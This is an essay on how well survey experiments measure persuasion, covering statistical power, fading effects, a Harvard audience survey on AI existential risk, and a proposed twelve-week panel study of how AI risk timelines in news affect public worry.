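A null result is more informative when researchers use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects they decided beforehand would be large enough to matter. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* used one to evaluate six short exercises intended to protect people against misleading claims. Any effect of the exercises on belief in climate change was smaller than 0.2 SD. That limit would be too high for testing messages that present AI catastrophe as near, because an effect of 0.1 SD would be typical.

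### Why small studies that succeed exaggerate

Suppose a near message raises worry by 0.1 SD, and many researchers test it with 100 people in each group. The observed difference must reach about 0.28 SD to be statistically significant, so only about one experiment in ten will find a significant effect. The average effect in those experiments will be about 0.34 SD, more than three times the true effect.

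The small early experiments on construal level theory probably exaggerated its effects in the same way. The experiment in which French students related climate change to their own lives was also small, so its effect, if real, is probably smaller than it looked.

### Attention and politeness

Most experiments measure concern immediately after people read the text. Someone who has just read about AI replacing nurses may report more worry because nurses are still on her mind, then return to her usual level within hours. Her answer was honest, but a campaigner can learn little from it about how she will feel when she votes.

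Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. In 2019, Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated several survey experiments and told some participants the researchers' hypothesis. This barely changed the results, even when Mummolo and Peterson offered participants money for answering as the hypothesis predicted. Demand effects are therefore probably a smaller problem than attention in anonymous online surveys, but they may matter more when people have just spent an hour in a room with the speaker.

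### An evening at Harvard

That was the situation at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

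Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. Of about 180 people who attended, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and the two men could match 89 who answered both. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports these changes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of existential risk | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate of existential risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
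| Average confidence in that estimate (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Strongly agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 73% | 85% |

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The average rose by about six points, which would be roughly a quarter of an SD if estimates had an SD of 25 points.

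Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The experts had probably heard the arguments before, which would fit Bernauer and McGrath's explanation. They didn't simply have less room to go up, because both groups started with similar estimates. However, ten experts are too few to say much about.

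Without a control group, it is hard to know how much of the change the arguments caused, and an audience that chose to come may not react as other people would. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second, the average change is too high. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some social pressure to give higher estimates, though the survey was anonymous. The only follow-up survey came straight after the event, so it can't show what the audience thought a month later.

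### How quickly effects fade

Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood followed people for longer. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022), they describe an experiment on climate news with four waves of surveys, the last of which 2,898 Americans completed. People first read science coverage or something else. In the second and third waves, according to The Independent's *Scientific coverage of climate crisis can change minds, but only fleetingly*, they read one of four things:

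- another science article;
- an opinion article that was sceptical of climate science;
- an article about the partisan argument over climate change;
- an article on an unrelated subject.

In the fourth wave they read nothing and only answered questions.

Science coverage immediately made readers' beliefs more accurate and raised their support for government action, even among Republicans and people who rejected human-caused climate change. Both effects then faded. Sceptical opinion articles weakened them further, but articles about partisan conflict did not. In George Washington University's *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content* (2022), Porter says the benefits of science coverage are "all but eliminated" after people read sceptical articles.

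In 2010 Dennis Chong and James Druckman published two experiments on competing political messages. When people received both sides at once, the messages cancelled out. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the later message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it.

Speaking last may not be the best strategy for a campaigner when people choose what they read, because in these experiments the researchers chose for them. When Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, let participants choose their own articles about health care policy, people kept the opinion they had formed from the first message and rejected later arguments. The effect of a first warning about AI may therefore last longer among people who go on to read more about AI by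 choice, and so may the effect of a first article that calls such warnings hype.

### Persuasion that lasts

Some messages have lasting effects. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby found that people who were given a newspaper opinion piece on policy moved towards the writer's view by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Much of the change remained a month later. An opinion piece argues at length for one proposal, whereas a typical near message describes a danger without saying what to do about it.

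The effects of conversations with AI models can also last. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with an AI model. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was no higher two months later. In a larger British study published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI models about political issues were more persuasive than a written message of about 200 words. After a month, 36% to 42% of the conversations' initial effect remained.

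One likely reason is that an AI model can answer a person's particular doubts, which a leaflet can't do. A reader who thinks engineers could simply switch off a dangerous AI system will probably dismiss a text that ignores this objection, but in a conversation she could ask about it. This advantage has nothing to do with making the danger feel near, though.

Advertising campaigns have also produced changes that seem to last for months. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* measured the effects of three sets of climate adverts 6, 80, 154 and 229 days after launch. Two sets had lasting effects. One of them raised the odds of holding an accurate belief about the speed of climate change to about 2.3 times those in the comparison group. If half the comparison group held that belief, about 69% of the campaign group would. The third set had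 no significant effect, probably because of a badly worded question.

These effects are much larger than those of most single texts, which is a reason for caution. The studies were quasi-experiments, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would have prevented. The delays are also counted from a campaign's launch, and some people may have seen the adverts more recently or several times.

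### What a null result says about months of news

People who follow the news may read about AI every week, so the effect of one text matters less than how the effects add up. That depends heavily on how fast they fade. Suppose one article raises worry by 0.05 SD, which an experiment the size of Menon and Zhang's would usually miss. If someone reads one such article a week for six months and each has the same initial effect, the total just after the last one would be:

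| How fast the effect fades | Total effect after 26 articles |
|---|---|
| By half every week | 0.1 SD |
| By half every four weeks | 0.3 SD |
| Not at all | 1.3 SD |

The same null result in a one-text experiment is compatible with all three. The last figure is surely too high, because the tenth article mostly repeats what the first nine said. But *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that repeating a claim just once made it seem truer, even when it contradicted what people already believed about climate change. Repetition might therefore make "within three years" more believable without any new evidence, and it might do the same for the claim that AI companies exaggerate.

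In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, the public's expectations barely changed over nine months of news coverage, possibly because real coverage contains both claims. This is some evidence against a large cumulative effect, but the question was about how important AI will be, not how dangerous, and the surveys had no comparison group that had missed the news.

Finding out how long the effect lasts would take a panel experiment, which questions the same people several times. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* is a useful model. It gave people a text meant to protect them against a misleading climate petition, then tested them immediately, after about ten days or after about 30. Some received the text again on day ten, so the study could compare the effects of receiving it once and twice.

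For AI, researchers could send participants one short news item a week for 12 weeks, after asking everyone about their expectations, worry and policy views. They would randomly assign people to four groups:

- **Repeated near dates:** every item is about AI and mentions a forecast that it will escape human control within a few years.
- **Repeated distant dates:** the same items mention a forecast for late in the century.
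- **One near date:** the first item is the same as in the near group, and the rest are about something else.
- **No AI items:** every item is about something else.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether the date matters when people hear it repeatedly, and comparing the first and third would show what repetition adds. The researchers should ask their questions again at the end of the 12 weeks and three months later, preferably in a survey that seems unrelated to the news items, so that neither attention nor politeness inflates the answers.

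To detect a difference of 0.1 SD, the researchers would normally need about 1,570 people per group at the end. Asking the questions beforehand lowers that number, because they can subtract much of the variation that existed from the start. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, about 800 per group would be enough, or 3,200 across four groups. If a third of participants drop out, they would have to recruit about 4,800.

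Dropout could also bias the results. People who find weekly warnings about AI tiresome may leave the near group, and those who stay would then look more worried even if the warnings had changed nobody's mind. The researchers could reduce this bias by paying people mainly for finishing the surveys, whether or not they open the news items, and by comparing everyone originally assigned to each group. Recording who opens the items would then show how many people choose to keep reading about a danger after hearing that it is close.
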